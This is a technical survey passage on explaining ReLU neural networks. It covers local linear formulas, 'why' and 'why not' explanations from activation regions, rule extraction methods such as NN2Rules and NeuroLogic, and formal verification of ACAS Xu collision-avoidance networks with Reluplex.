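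The network classified test flower number 5 as virginica. In the first layer, neurons 2, 3 and 8 carried most of the signal, and neurons 5, 6 and 7 added a little. Petal width acted mainly through neurons 2, 3 and 8, and petal length and sepal length mainly through neurons 3 and 6. In the second layer, neuron 1 combined the outputs of neurons 2, 3 and 8 and contributed most to the virginica score. Barua and colleagues drew these paths with line widths proportional to the absolute value of weight times input, so the drawing doesn't show whether a connection raises or lowers the next sum. The multiplied-out formula includes the signs, and in it the petal measurements had the most influence on the classification. In a deeper network, with layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons, petal width again made a large positive contribution to a test flower's result, petal length made a smaller one, and the two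 sepal contributions largely cancelled.

Barua and colleagues compared Re3 with LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate each feature's contribution by feeding altered copies of a case to the network. They repeated each method 50 times on 15 cases with different random seeds. On Spambase, a table of emails with 57 features, LIME's most important feature changed 648 times and SHAP's 419 times. Re3's never changed, because its calculation has no random step. On Iris, the three methods ranked the features almost identically, but on Spambase the rank correlation between Re3 and LIME was only 0.48 for the deepest network. The altered copies can fall in other regions, so LIME describes the network's behaviour over a wider area than the local formula does, and the low correlation isn't evidence against either method.

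Re3's contributions are exact for a classifier's scores but not for the probabilities that many classifiers compute from them. To get a contribution to the probability, Re3 multiplies each contribution to the score by the slope of the probability curve at that score. Barua and colleagues call the result exact, but it isn't, because the curve isn't straight. Suppose the credit network turned its score y into a probability with the usual formula 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ). The applicant's score of 1 would give a probability of 0.731, which is 0.231 above the value at y = 0. The slope at y = 1 is 0.197, so the contributions would add up to only 0.197.

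The other limit is how far a case can change before a neuron switches on or off and the linear formula no longer holds. In the Iris network with two hidden layers, the median distance to the nearest switch was 0.145, and for a tenth of the test flowers it was at most 0.032. With three hidden layers, the median fell to 0.109, and only 6.7% of the flowers had a distance above 0.5. These figures are rough because Barua and colleagues apply the distance formula for first-layer neurons to every layer. For neurons in later layers, that formula measures distance between outputs of the previous layer, not between inputs.

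### "Why" and "why not"

The region's borders can also serve as an explanation. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2025), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, use them to explain why the network gave its answer in a particular case and why it didn't give another. They had control systems for autonomous machines in mind, but the method works for any classifier made of ordinary ReLU layers.

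For a "why" answer, they record the activation pattern and write one inequality per neuron, stating that its sum is positive or that it isn't. They then add the condition that the chosen class has the highest score. For the approved applicant this gives four inequalities:

x₁ > 3
x₁ > 4
x₂ < 2
x₁ − x₂ > 2.5

The next step removes inequalities that follow from the others. For each one, we use linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints, to find how far its left-hand side can go under the remaining inequalities. Without x₁ > 3, income still can't fall below 4, so that inequality is redundant. Without the last one, x₁ − x₂ could fall almost to 2, so it has to stay. The other two are also necessary, so the "why" answer consists of the last three lines.

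To answer a "why not" question, the method first checks whether any input in the same region would get the other class. If so, the answer is that the local formula gives the actual class for this input. Otherwise, the method flips one neuron in the activation pattern at a time and uses a linear program to check whether any input has both the new pattern and the other class. If no single flip works, it tries pairs of neurons, then sets of three, and so on. Once it finds a pattern that works, it returns the inequalities on which the two patterns differ.

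For an applicant with an income of 2.5 and a debt of 6, all three neurons are off. The score in this region is y = −1, so the bank refuses everyone in it. Flipping h₁ leads to the region with incomes between 3 and 4, where the score is at most −0.5. Flipping h₂ alone would require an income both above 4 and below 3, so no such region exists. Flipping h₃ leads to the region with debts below 2, where y = 1 − x₂ is positive for debts below 1. The search stops there and explains the refusal by saying that the applicant's debt isn't below 2.

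Woods and colleagues call both kinds of answer "minimally complete". The list of inequalities in the "why" answer is minimally complete only as a description of this part of this region, and a shorter rule for approval would also be correct. In the example, the bank approves everyone with an income above 4.5, whatever their debt, so that single condition is enough for the applicant with an income of 5. The list includes x₂ < 2 because a neuron switches there, although an applicant with the same income and a debt of 3 would also get the loan.

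Another way to test minimality is to check which features matter to the answer. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes a simple method that formally checks, one feature at a time, whether each can be dropped. If we fix the applicant's income at 5 and let the debt vary, the answer never changes, so this method would drop debt from the explanation. The method can be slow and sometimes keeps more features than necessary.

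The "why not" answer minimizes the number of flipped neurons, so it can mislead somebody who wants to know what to change. To be approved this way, the refused applicant would have to reduce the debt from 6 to below 1, a change of more than 5. Raising the income from 2.5 to just above 4.5, a change of about 2, would also bring approval. The search doesn't reach this option because it stops after one flip, and the income path crosses two switches, at 3 and 4. The answer is also incomplete because it gives the border of the region, not the decision boundary. With a debt of 1.5, the applicant would meet the condition and still be refused, with y = −0.5.

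Woods and colleagues report no experiments or user tests, and they concede that the answers are arguably "not very satisfying" because the inequalities are complex and numerous. Every neuron adds an inequality, which usually involves every input. For a network with Re3's largest layout on the Spambase table, the list for one email could start with 29 inequalities of 57 coefficients each, or 1,653 coefficients in total.

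A suggested alternative is to give the range of each input, which is much easier to read. For the approved applicant, the ranges are an income above 4 and a debt below 2. But someone with an income of 4.1 and a debt of 1.9 fits both ranges and has a score of −0.3, so the ranges are not exact. Computing them from the region's corners also becomes impractical with many inputs, because a box in 35 dimensions has more than 34 billion corners.

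### Listing the regions

Explaining the whole network, rather than one case, requires the formulas of all its regions. In principle, one can find them layer by layer. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network that has two inputs and layers of 2 and 4 neurons. The first layer creates four regions, and the second divides these into 11, 5, 5 and 1, for a total of 22.

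Most possible activation patterns match no input, so checking them all would waste most of the work. One alternative is to move from region to region by flipping neurons, as in the "why not" search. Woods and colleagues describe an algorithm by Balestriero and LeCun (2024) as the best known way to list every region. Its running time is proportional to the number of regions that exist, but it has to solve many linear programs. Woods and colleagues also describe PICE (2024), which uses a full list of regions to find exact "why not" answers, and a faster version that gives only a lower bound on the probability that its answer is right.

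For a network with N = 160 neurons and d = 35 inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's estimate for random weights, Nᵈ/d!, gives about 10³⁷ regions, too many for any algorithm to list. Sudjianto and colleagues therefore listed only the regions that contain training data. They ran each training case through the network, recorded its activation pattern and computed one formula for each distinct pattern. OpenBox (2018) had already used local formulas to give exact explanations. Sudjianto and colleagues, two of whom worked at Wells Fargo, turned the approach into a toolkit for checking and simplifying models, including credit models.

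The largest example was a credit dataset from FICO, a credit-scoring company, with 9,871 cases and 35 features. The network had four hidden layers of 40 neurons. About 7,900 training cases fell into 7,423 regions, so the network used nearly one formula per applicant. Of these regions, 98.2% contained either a single case or cases that all had the same outcome. A smaller network, with two layers of 20 neurons, predicted house prices in Boston from 13 features. It had 155 regions with data, and 52.9% of them contained a single house.

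The formula for a region with one applicant still describes the network exactly there. But the data hardly constrain its coefficients, so Sudjianto and colleagues regard such formulas as unreliable and interpret only the formulas of larger regions. Even those may be useless outside their own regions. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For a network that separates two noisy rings of points, the formula of the most populated region had an AUC of 0.74 on that region's 62 points and 0.50 on the whole training set.

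Barua and colleagues found the same growth in much smaller networks. The table gives the number of regions that contained training data.

| Dataset | Features | One layer (8) | Two layers (8, 4) | Three layers (16, 8, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 12 | 17 | 35 |
| Wheat seeds | 7 | 26 | 33 | 52 |
| Phone motion sensors | 6 | 66 | 116 | 1,226 |
| Diabetes survey | 16 | 14 | 30 | 1,456 |
| Spambase | 57 | 195 | 357 | 1,981 |

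An exact explanation can sometimes be short. The diabetes survey has 253,680 entries, but the smallest network placed its training cases in only 14 of the 256 conceivable patterns, and two regions contained 87.8% of the test cases. Two formulas with 16 coefficients each therefore explain most of this network's predictions exactly. With three hidden layers, the two largest regions covered only 10.9%. A list of regions based on training data can also miss regions that new cases fall into. On Spambase, the test emails fell into 507 regions of the deepest network, and 235 of these had contained no training email.

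To shorten the list, Sudjianto and colleagues merge connected regions with similar coefficients and attach regions with a single case or a single outcome to the nearest larger region. An optional step they call flattening simplifies the network further. They report that merging sometimes improves predictions, which is plausible if many of the small regions reflect noise in the training data. But after merging, the formulas no longer match the original network exactly.

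### One formula per cluster

*Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network* (2021) takes the clusters a network divides its data into and measures each feature's importance within each cluster. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) uses larger clusters, so that many activation patterns share one linear formula, and fixes the number of formulas in advance.

REALM begins by training a network with a single wide hidden layer to imitate the original network. For tabular data, the original had hidden layers of 256 and 64 neurons, and the copy had one layer of 256. REALM then records the copy's activation pattern for each training case, groups similar patterns into clusters, and fits one linear model per cluster. A prediction is a weighted average of these models, but nearly all the weight usually goes to one of them. A separate linear model, the explanatory gate, predicts from the inputs which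 cluster a case belongs to.

Cheng and colleagues tested REALM on three tables covering forest types, hourly bike rentals and Californian house values. The forest-type scores are AUCs, so higher is better. The scores for the other two are root-mean-square errors, which measure the typical size of an error, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Clusters | Original network | One-layer copy | REALM | Single linear model |
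|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest types | 30 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.963 | 0.937 |
| Bike rentals | 50 | 89.5 | 90.4 | 142.3 | 203.5 |
| House values | 150 | 0.515 | 0.525 | 0.608 | 0.830 |

Copying the network into one layer reduced accuracy very little. Most of the loss came from replacing the copy's many local formulas with one linear model per cluster, which raised the error for bike rentals by more than half. REALM was still clearly better than a single linear model on all three tables.

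Adding clusters doesn't always improve accuracy. For bike rentals, the average error was lowest with 10 clusters, at 134.7, so a shorter explanation would also have been more accurate. For house values, accuracy kept improving with more clusters, but Cheng and colleagues stopped at 150 because going to 200 improved it little. With so many clusters, the gate reproduced the assignments less accurately (AUC 0.738, compared with at least 0.988 on the other two tables).

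The result is still long, though much shorter than thousands of formulas. In the largest cluster, the linear models kept all 54 features for forest types, all 8 for house values and about 17 of 19 for bike rentals. If the other clusters are similar, the house value model has about 1,200 coefficients. A feature's coefficient can also change sign between clusters. Greater age raised a house's predicted value in one cluster and lowered it in another, so a reader can't summarise the effect of age without specifying the cluster.

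REALM's coefficients also describe a substitute for the original network. Woods and colleagues reject substitutes for safety work because nothing guarantees that they reflect how the original model reaches its decisions. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee this either, since two models can make the same number of errors on different cases. If a bank kept using the original network, an applicant could receive an explanation from REALM for a decision that REALM would not have made. The bank could avoid this by using REALM to make the decisions. The coefficients and cluster weights would then explain each decision exactly, but the decisions would be less accurate.

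## Tabular classifiers: if-then rules from hidden neurons

Most people find a rule such as "if the income is above 4 and the debt is below 2, approve" easier to follow than a linear formula, which weighs every feature at once. One way to get such rules from a trained network is to treat each hidden neuron as a yes/no condition. The resulting rules explain some networks exactly, but they only approximate most ReLU networks, and we can measure how good the approximation is in more than one way.

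### Two steps and a substitution

Take a network with three binary inputs, a, b and c, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b − 1)
h₂ = ReLU(c − a)
y = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

The answer is "yes" when y > 0. The first step is to find rules that give the output in terms of the hidden neurons. On binary inputs, each hidden neuron outputs 0 (off) or 1 (on), so y is positive whenever at least one of them is on, and the rule is "if h₁ or h₂ is on, the answer is yes".

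The second step is to find rules from the inputs to each hidden neuron. Here, h₁ is on only when a and b are both 1, and h₂ is on only when c is 1 and a is 0. Substituting these conditions into the first rule removes the neurons from it:

yes if (a and b) or (c and not a)

This rule gives the value of b when a is 1 and the value of c when a is 0, and it is right for all eight inputs. Each bracketed part is called a clause, and most of the methods below produce similar lists of clauses.

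This works because a neuron that is on always outputs 1 here. If we replace the first neuron with h₁ = ReLU(a + b + c − 1) and the output with y = h₁ + h₂ − 1.5, that is no longer true. At (1, 1, 1), h₁ outputs 2 and h₂ outputs 0, so y = 0.5 and the answer is "yes". At (1, 1, 0), h₁ outputs 1 and h₂ outputs 0, so y = −0.5 and the answer is "no". In both cases h₁ is on and h₂ is off, so no rule based only on which neurons are on can be right for both. Yet the network as a whole computes a very simple function, "b and c".

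### Why the early methods suited sigmoid neurons

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) traces rule extraction back to the late 1980s, when Gallant built expert systems from neurons that each stood for a combination of conditions. Networks of that period mostly used the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), instead of ReLU. A sigmoid neuron outputs nearly 0 when its input sum z is well below zero and nearly 1 when z is well above zero (0.993 at z = 5). If a sigmoid neuron is on, we therefore know roughly what it passes to the next layer, whereas a ReLU neuron that is on can pass on any positive number.

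The main difficulty was the number of combinations to search. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) credits Towell and Shavlik (1993) with reducing it by using rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". One such rule describes a neuron with five equal weights that switches on when at least three of its inputs are 1, whereas listing the combinations would take ten clauses. Real weights are rarely equal, so Towell and Shavlik grouped similar weights, gave each group its average, removed the groups that didn't matter and retrained the network.

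Setiono and Liu's NeuroRule (1995) pruned the network, then grouped each hidden neuron's outputs into a few clusters. It extracted rules layer by layer and rewrote them in terms of the inputs. Their NeuroLinear (1997) extended the method to continuous inputs. Both the averaging and the clustering change what the neurons compute, so the rules describe a simplified version of the network.

### Three measures

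Accuracy is the share of cases in which the rules' answer matches the label in the data. Agreement, which most papers call fidelity, is the share in which it matches the network's answer. Readability is harder to measure, so researchers usually use a count instead. For example, *CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) counts the conditions in all the rules.

As with REALM, the rules can be about as accurate as the network and still disagree with it. If both are 90% accurate, they may agree on as few as 80% of cases. Rules that agree closely with a network can also be inaccurate, because they reproduce its errors. On the FICO credit data, Hemker and colleagues' rules closely matched a network that predicted poorly, so the rules predicted poorly too.

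### NN2Rules: keeping the size of the output

By 2022, ReLU had long been the most common choice for hidden neurons, but Lal and Mithal (2022) write in *NN2Rules* that existing methods for reading rules from individual neurons still assumed nearly binary outputs. Their method stores a list for each neuron. Each entry pairs a condition on the inputs with the linear formula the neuron computes under that condition.

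Their example is a network that predicts whether a tomato is ripe. Let r be 1 for a red tomato and 0 for a yellow one, and let m be 1 for a medium or big tomato and 0 for a small one. The network then simplifies to

n₁ = ReLU(3r + m − 3)
n₂ = ReLU(r + m − 1)
score = n₁ + n₂ − 1

Both neurons output m for a red tomato, so its score is 2m − 1. They both output 0 for a yellow one, so its score is −1. Only red tomatoes that aren't small get a positive score, and NN2Rules returns two rules, "red and medium" and "red and big".

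In general, NN2Rules fixes the features one at a time, in a set order, and stops when the remaining features can no longer change whether the neuron is on. For later layers, it combines the conditions of the incoming neurons, takes the weighted sum of their formulas and repeats the search on the result. It never rounds, and every possible input meets one of the conditions, so the rules always give the same answer as the network. NN2Rules shows that rules extracted after training can match the network, although *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* describes the gap between older extracted rules and their networks as irreducible.

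The guarantee requires every feature to have a limited number of values. Lal and Mithal sorted numerical features into three bins before training, so two incomes in the same bin were identical inputs to the network. They tested networks with hidden layers of 6 and 3 neurons on four public datasets and listed only the rules for a positive answer. They also made a shorter list by keeping only the rules that matched at least one training case.

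| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules in full list | Rules in shorter list | Agreement of shorter list | Agreement where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car acceptability | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

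NN2Rules thus needed 12,802 rules to describe the positive answers about income from a network with nine hidden neurons. The training data contained only 1,793 distinct positive cases, so listing those would have been shorter, but the list would not cover new cases. The rule set is this long partly because NN2Rules checks features in a fixed order. If ripeness depended only on size, it would still need separate rules for big red tomatoes and big yellow ones, because it has to check colour first.

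Dropping the rules without training cases made the income list 23 times shorter and lowered agreement by less than one percentage point. For cars, dropping only 19 rules lowered agreement by 5.5 points. The last column matters to anyone who wants to use the rules to find out why a network makes mistakes. On the nursery data, the shorter list nearly always agreed with the network but reproduced only about half of its errors. The figures for cars in that column probably rest on very few cases, since all the published shares are multiples of one thirteenth.

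### One decision tree per layer

The opposite approach is to ignore the size of the neurons' outputs and see how much their on and off states explain alone. Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs*, did this for networks that classify images, including the handwritten digits of MNIST. They recorded which neurons in a layer were on for each of 55,000 training images and labelled each distinct pattern with its most common digit. They then fitted a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes/no questions, each about whether a particular neuron was on.

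The table shows the results for selected layers of a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons each, averaged over three sets of starting weights.

| Layer | Distinct patterns | Questions in tree | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.6% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.7% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.5% |
| 4 | 5,236 | 33 | 97.8% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.9% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.8% |

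All these trees were 100% accurate on the training images. For the first layer that means little, because almost every image has its own pattern and a large enough tree can memorise them. The size of the tree and its accuracy on new images are more informative. By the fourth layer, 33 questions separate the digits about as well as the whole network does, and later layers mainly simplify the separation. The tenth layer needs nine questions, the minimum for a tree with ten possible answers.

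Narrow layers mix the classes more. In the fifth layer of a network with 20 neurons per layer, four oddly written fives had the same pattern as 3,221 threes, so no tree that uses only this pattern could tell them apart.

Mouton and Davel took the similar accuracies as a sign that the trees closely mimic the network. But two classifiers that are each about 97.8% accurate could still disagree on more than 4% of the images, so a direct measure of agreement would have been more convincing. The trees also complete only the first of the two steps, since a reader can't interpret a question about neuron 66 without a description of that neuron. Instead of giving input rules, Mouton and Davel averaged the images that shared each series of answers. The averages showed, for instance, that neuron 66 in the last layer was on only for zeros.

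They also tried to simplify the trees by dropping rare patterns. In the fourth layer, dropping patterns with fewer than 100 images cut the tree from 33 questions to 9 and lowered accuracy on new images from 97.8% to 94.8%. The tenth layer's tree already had 9 questions, so dropping patterns only made it less accurate.

### NeuroLogic: a threshold for each neuron

With several hidden layers, substitution can produce very many rules. Suppose a rule has three conditions on neurons, and each can be met in ten ways. Replacing the conditions one by one gives up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 rules, and the next layer multiplies them again. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this multiplication with ECLAIRE, a method that looks for rules on the inputs that predict when all three conditions hold together. They tested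 it on a version of XOR with ten inputs, of which only two matter, so four rules are enough to describe the task. An older method called DeepRED produced an average of 9,150 rules, and ECLAIRE produced 87.

NeuroLogic, the method of Geng and colleagues, uses a single layer, usually the last hidden one, rather than working through all the layers. It gives each neuron a threshold for each class, which can be any value, not just zero. The method chooses the threshold that maximises purity, the share of the class's cases at or above the threshold plus the share of all other cases below it. If 90% of the class is at or above the threshold and 90% of the other cases are below it, the purity is 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. NeuroLogic keeps the neurons with the highest purity for each class and turns each into a condition of the form "this neuron's output is at least t".

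It then checks which conditions hold for each training case in the class. Every combination that occurs becomes a clause, and a decision tree reduces these clauses to a shorter set.

The second toy network answers "yes" at (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). NeuroLogic gives each neuron a single threshold. For h₁ it chooses 1, because that gives a purity of 1 + 4/6, or 1.67, while a threshold of 2 gives 1.5. For h₂ it also chooses 1, with a purity of 1.33. These thresholds only test whether each neuron is on, which isn't enough to reproduce this network's answers. A tree that gives each combination its most common answer would return "yes if both conditions hold" and get (1, 1, 1) wrong, for an agreement of 7/8.

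For tables, NeuroLogic's last step is to fit a decision tree or a short formula that predicts from the inputs whether a condition holds. As Geng and colleagues define this step, it uses only cases from the class in question, which could produce wrong rules. In the toy network, the condition on h₁ holds for both "yes" cases, so a tree fitted to those two cases would learn that it always holds. The condition on h₂ would become "a is 0". The combined rule would be "yes if a is 0", which is wrong for three of the four inputs with a = 0 and misses (1, 1, 1). The fit should include cases from outside the class, because a condition that all members of a class share is what separates them from other cases.

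Geng and colleagues compared NeuroLogic with ECLAIRE and CGXplain on four tasks: computing the ten-input XOR, predicting a breast tumour's oestrogen receptor status, predicting its type, and separating gamma rays from other particles in simulated telescope data (MAGIC). The two tumour tasks each used about 1,000 features. The networks had two or three hidden layers of 16 to 128 neurons.

| Task | Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Rules | Conditions in total |
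|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | ECLAIRE | 91.8% | 91.4% | 87.0 | 263 |
| | CGXplain | 96.7% | 92.4% | 3.6 | 10 |
| | NeuroLogic | 89.6% | 90.3% | 10.8 | about 73 |
| Receptor status | ECLAIRE | 94.1% | 94.7% | 48.3 | 138 |
| | CGXplain | 92.4% | 94.7% | 5.9 | 22 |
| | NeuroLogic | 92.8% | 92.7% | 5.8 | about 21 |
| Tumour type | ECLAIRE | 88.9% | 89.4% | 30.0 | 75 |
| | CGXplain | 89.4% | 89.1% | 5.2 | 28 |
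| | NeuroLogic | 90.7% | 92.0% | 3.6 | about 10 |
| MAGIC | ECLAIRE | 84.6% | 87.4% | 392.2 | 1,513 |
| | CGXplain | 84.4% | 91.5% | 7.4 | 12 |
| | NeuroLogic | 84.6% | 90.8% | 6.0 | about 22 |

The last column differs from the published comparison, which gives an "average clause length" of 27.8 for CGXplain on tumour type and 2.7 for NeuroLogic. The 27.8 appears to be the total number of conditions in all the rules, and the 2.7 the average number in one rule. ECLAIRE's figure for XOR, 263, is about its 87 rules multiplied by the 3.03 conditions per rule that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported. NeuroLogic's figure for XOR, 6.8, can't be a total because there are 10.8 clauses and each needs at least one condition. We calculated the approximate totals for NeuroLogic in the table by multiplying its average number of clauses by its average clause length.

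Geng and colleagues conclude that NeuroLogic consistently gives the most concise explanations. But by the totals for all three methods, it is the most concise only for tumour type. It is about level with CGXplain for receptor status and longer than CGXplain for XOR and MAGIC. Its conditions may also be harder to read than you would expect from the count, because they define clauses over neurons, and each neuron's condition can have its own decision tree behind it. NeuroLogic was faster than both other methods on every task, taking 6 seconds for receptor status, compared with 463 for CGXplain.

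Geng and colleagues also applied the method to a much larger network, DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million parameters that sorted tweets into four emotions. Rules over neurons in the last layer used 114 clauses and were 80.58% accurate, almost the same as the model's 80.59%. To link the neurons to words, they masked one word at a time and noted which conditions changed. The resulting word rules for sadness had an F1 score of 0.499, where 1 would mean finding every sad tweet and no others. A standard list of emotional words scored 0.297. Accuracy and F1 aren't directly comparable, but the drop suggests that most of the loss occurs in translating neurons into words.

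### What an improvement costs

Better agreement with the network often requires many more rules. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with a decision tree method that learned from the network's answers without looking at its hidden neurons. On MiniBooNE, a large particle physics dataset, the tree method used 151 rules to reach 94.1% agreement, and ECLAIRE used 1,485 to reach 94.6%. On MAGIC, going from 58 rules to 396 raised agreement from 85.4% to 87.4%. CGXplain later did better than either with about seven rules, so some of the extra rules were due to the method rather than the network.

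Long lists of rules can also be poor explanations. For a network that recognised the 26 letters of the alphabet with 95% accuracy, ECLAIRE produced 1,219 rules that matched the network's predictions only 55.7% of the time. ECLAIRE also combines its rules by voting, so a reader who finds a rule that fits a case can't be sure of the answer without checking the others.

A rule that corrects one of the network's errors raises accuracy but lowers agreement with the network. NN2Rules' shorter list for contraception was slightly more accurate than the network, at 65.4% compared with 64.7%, but described it less exactly. CGXplain's rules for XOR were right 96.7% of the time but agreed with the network only 92.4% of the time. In Hemker and colleagues' own test on XOR, the method found nearly the exact thresholds that define the task, and rules from the hidden layers added nothing. The resulting rules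 explain XOR very well but contain no information from inside the network.

High scores can also come from an easy task. In the tumour type data, 91.3% of patients have the same type, so a rule with no conditions that always predicts this type is slightly more accurate than NeuroLogic, which scores 90.7%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues recommend the AUC for such imbalanced data because a constant prediction scores only 0.5.

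NN2Rules' full lists agree with the network on every possible input by construction. For all the other rules extracted from trained networks, including NN2Rules' shorter lists, agreement was measured only on samples, so those rules may fail on untested inputs. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that deciding whether a rule holds for every input of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A linear program can quickly check whether one activation pattern contains an input that breaks the rule, but the number of patterns can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and no known method avoids this growth in all cases. This result concerns the worst case, and a verifier can still determine whether a rule holds for many particular networks, including one for aircraft collision avoidance whose rules over neuron states have formal proofs.

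## Aircraft collision avoidance: rules from inner layers with proofs

The aircraft collision avoidance networks come from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft in the US Federal Aviation Administration's ACAS X family. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes near, the system advises the drone whether to turn. The networks are small and their inputs are physical quantities, but a wrong answer could cause a collision. Testing a rule on a sample of inputs is therefore not enough, so researchers have tried to prove that each rule about these networks holds for every input it covers.

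### From a table to 45 networks

Each network has five inputs.

| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder, in feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the drone's heading |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, measured from the drone's heading |
| v_own | speed of the drone, in feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder, in feet per second |

The angles are in radians and increase counterclockwise from −π to π. A positive θ means the intruder is on the left, and a ψ of π or −π means it is flying opposite to the drone. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Weak turns are 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns are 3. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

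Engineers originally stored these scores in a table. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after thinning by a factor of 180, it held 600 million numbers and needed over 2 gigabytes. They estimated that older certified aircraft computers could handle about 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. A single large ReLU network could approximate the table with 2.4 megabytes, but computing an advisory took 50 times as long as looking one up in the table.

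The table also depends on the previous advisory and on the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine times. Only one network has to run in a given situation, so this removed the extra computing time. In ten million simulated encounters, the rate of near collisions was about the same with the networks (1.45 per 10,000) as with the table (1.47 per 10,000), although the networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often.

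Julian and colleagues describe networks with six hidden layers of 45 neurons. The networks that other researchers later verified have six hidden layers of 50 neurons, for a total of 300 hidden neurons and 13,305 weights and biases per network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes storing the table as binary decision diagrams instead of neural networks. These diagrams represent a function as a graph of yes/no choices.

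### Decision patterns

In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) looked for rules of the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the network gives this answer". They call the condition a decision pattern. It fixes the states of some neurons, here in a single layer, and leaves the others free, so it can cover many linear regions.

One of their examples is a network with two hidden layers:

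h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
g₁ = ReLU(0.5h₁ − 0.2h₂)
g₂ = ReLU(0.1h₂ − 0.5h₁)

The answer is "class 1" when g₁ > g₂. To find a rule, we first run some inputs through the network and record the states of the neurons in one layer.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
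| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

Next, we fit a decision tree to the states, as Mouton and Davel did for images. A branch is pure if all the recorded inputs that reach its end have the same answer, and each pure branch becomes a candidate rule. If the tree splits on h₂ first, the branch "h₂ is off" is pure because both inputs in it belong to class 1.

A program called a solver then searches all inputs, not just the recorded ones, for one that meets the condition but gets a different answer. One such input is (−1, 0), where all four neurons are off, so g₁ isn't greater than g₂. Gopinath and colleagues respond to a counterexample by adding to the rule every neuron in the layer that had the same state for all the recorded inputs the rule covers. Here h₁ was on for both, so the new candidate is "h₁ is on and h₂ is off", which is correct for every input. If this rule had failed too, they would have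 required every neuron in the layer to have the state it had for a single input, and discarded the rule if that also failed.

### How the solver proves a rule

They used Reluplex, a solver that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced. It takes a description of a counterexample and either finds an input that fits or proves that none exists.

The description has two unknowns for each hidden neuron, its sum z and its output a. Each z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a bias, and the conditions on the inputs, neuron states and scores are linear inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, can handle everything except the links a = max(0, z). One could split each link into two linear cases, on (a = z) and off (a = 0), but 300 neurons would give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

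Reluplex avoids most of these cases by letting a and z disagree at first and repairing them later. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and look for an input between 0 and 1 whose output is between 0.5 and 1:

1. All unknowns start at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises y to 0.5.
2. Since y = a₁ + a₂, it raises a₁ to 0.5.
3. Now a₁ no longer matches its sum, which is still 0, so Reluplex raises z₁ to 0.5.
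4. Since z₁ = x and z₂ = −x, it sets x to 0.5 and z₂ to −0.5. The second neuron is off, which matches a₂ = 0, so x = 0.5 is a solution.

To prove that there is no solution, Reluplex works out how large or small each unknown can be. A counterexample to "if h₁ is on and h₂ is off, the answer is class 1" would need h₁ > 0, h₂ = 0 and g₁ ≤ g₂. The first two conditions make the sum inside g₁ 0.5h₁, which is positive, and the sum inside g₂ −0.5h₁, which is negative. So g₁ is on and g₂ is off, which contradicts g₁ ≤ g₂. This proves the rule without splitting any neuron into cases.

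In larger networks, Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Each case adds an inequality, which tightens the limits on other neurons. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

One property they proved concerns the network for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and no remaining vertical separation. The network always advises a strong right turn if the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, 11 to 23 degrees to the left of straight ahead, and flying within 0.3 degrees of the opposite direction. The property covers drone speeds of 100 to 400 feet per second and intruder speeds of up to 400 feet per second. The proof took 19,355 seconds (about 5.4 hours) and 58,914 splits, with at most 46 neurons split at the same time.

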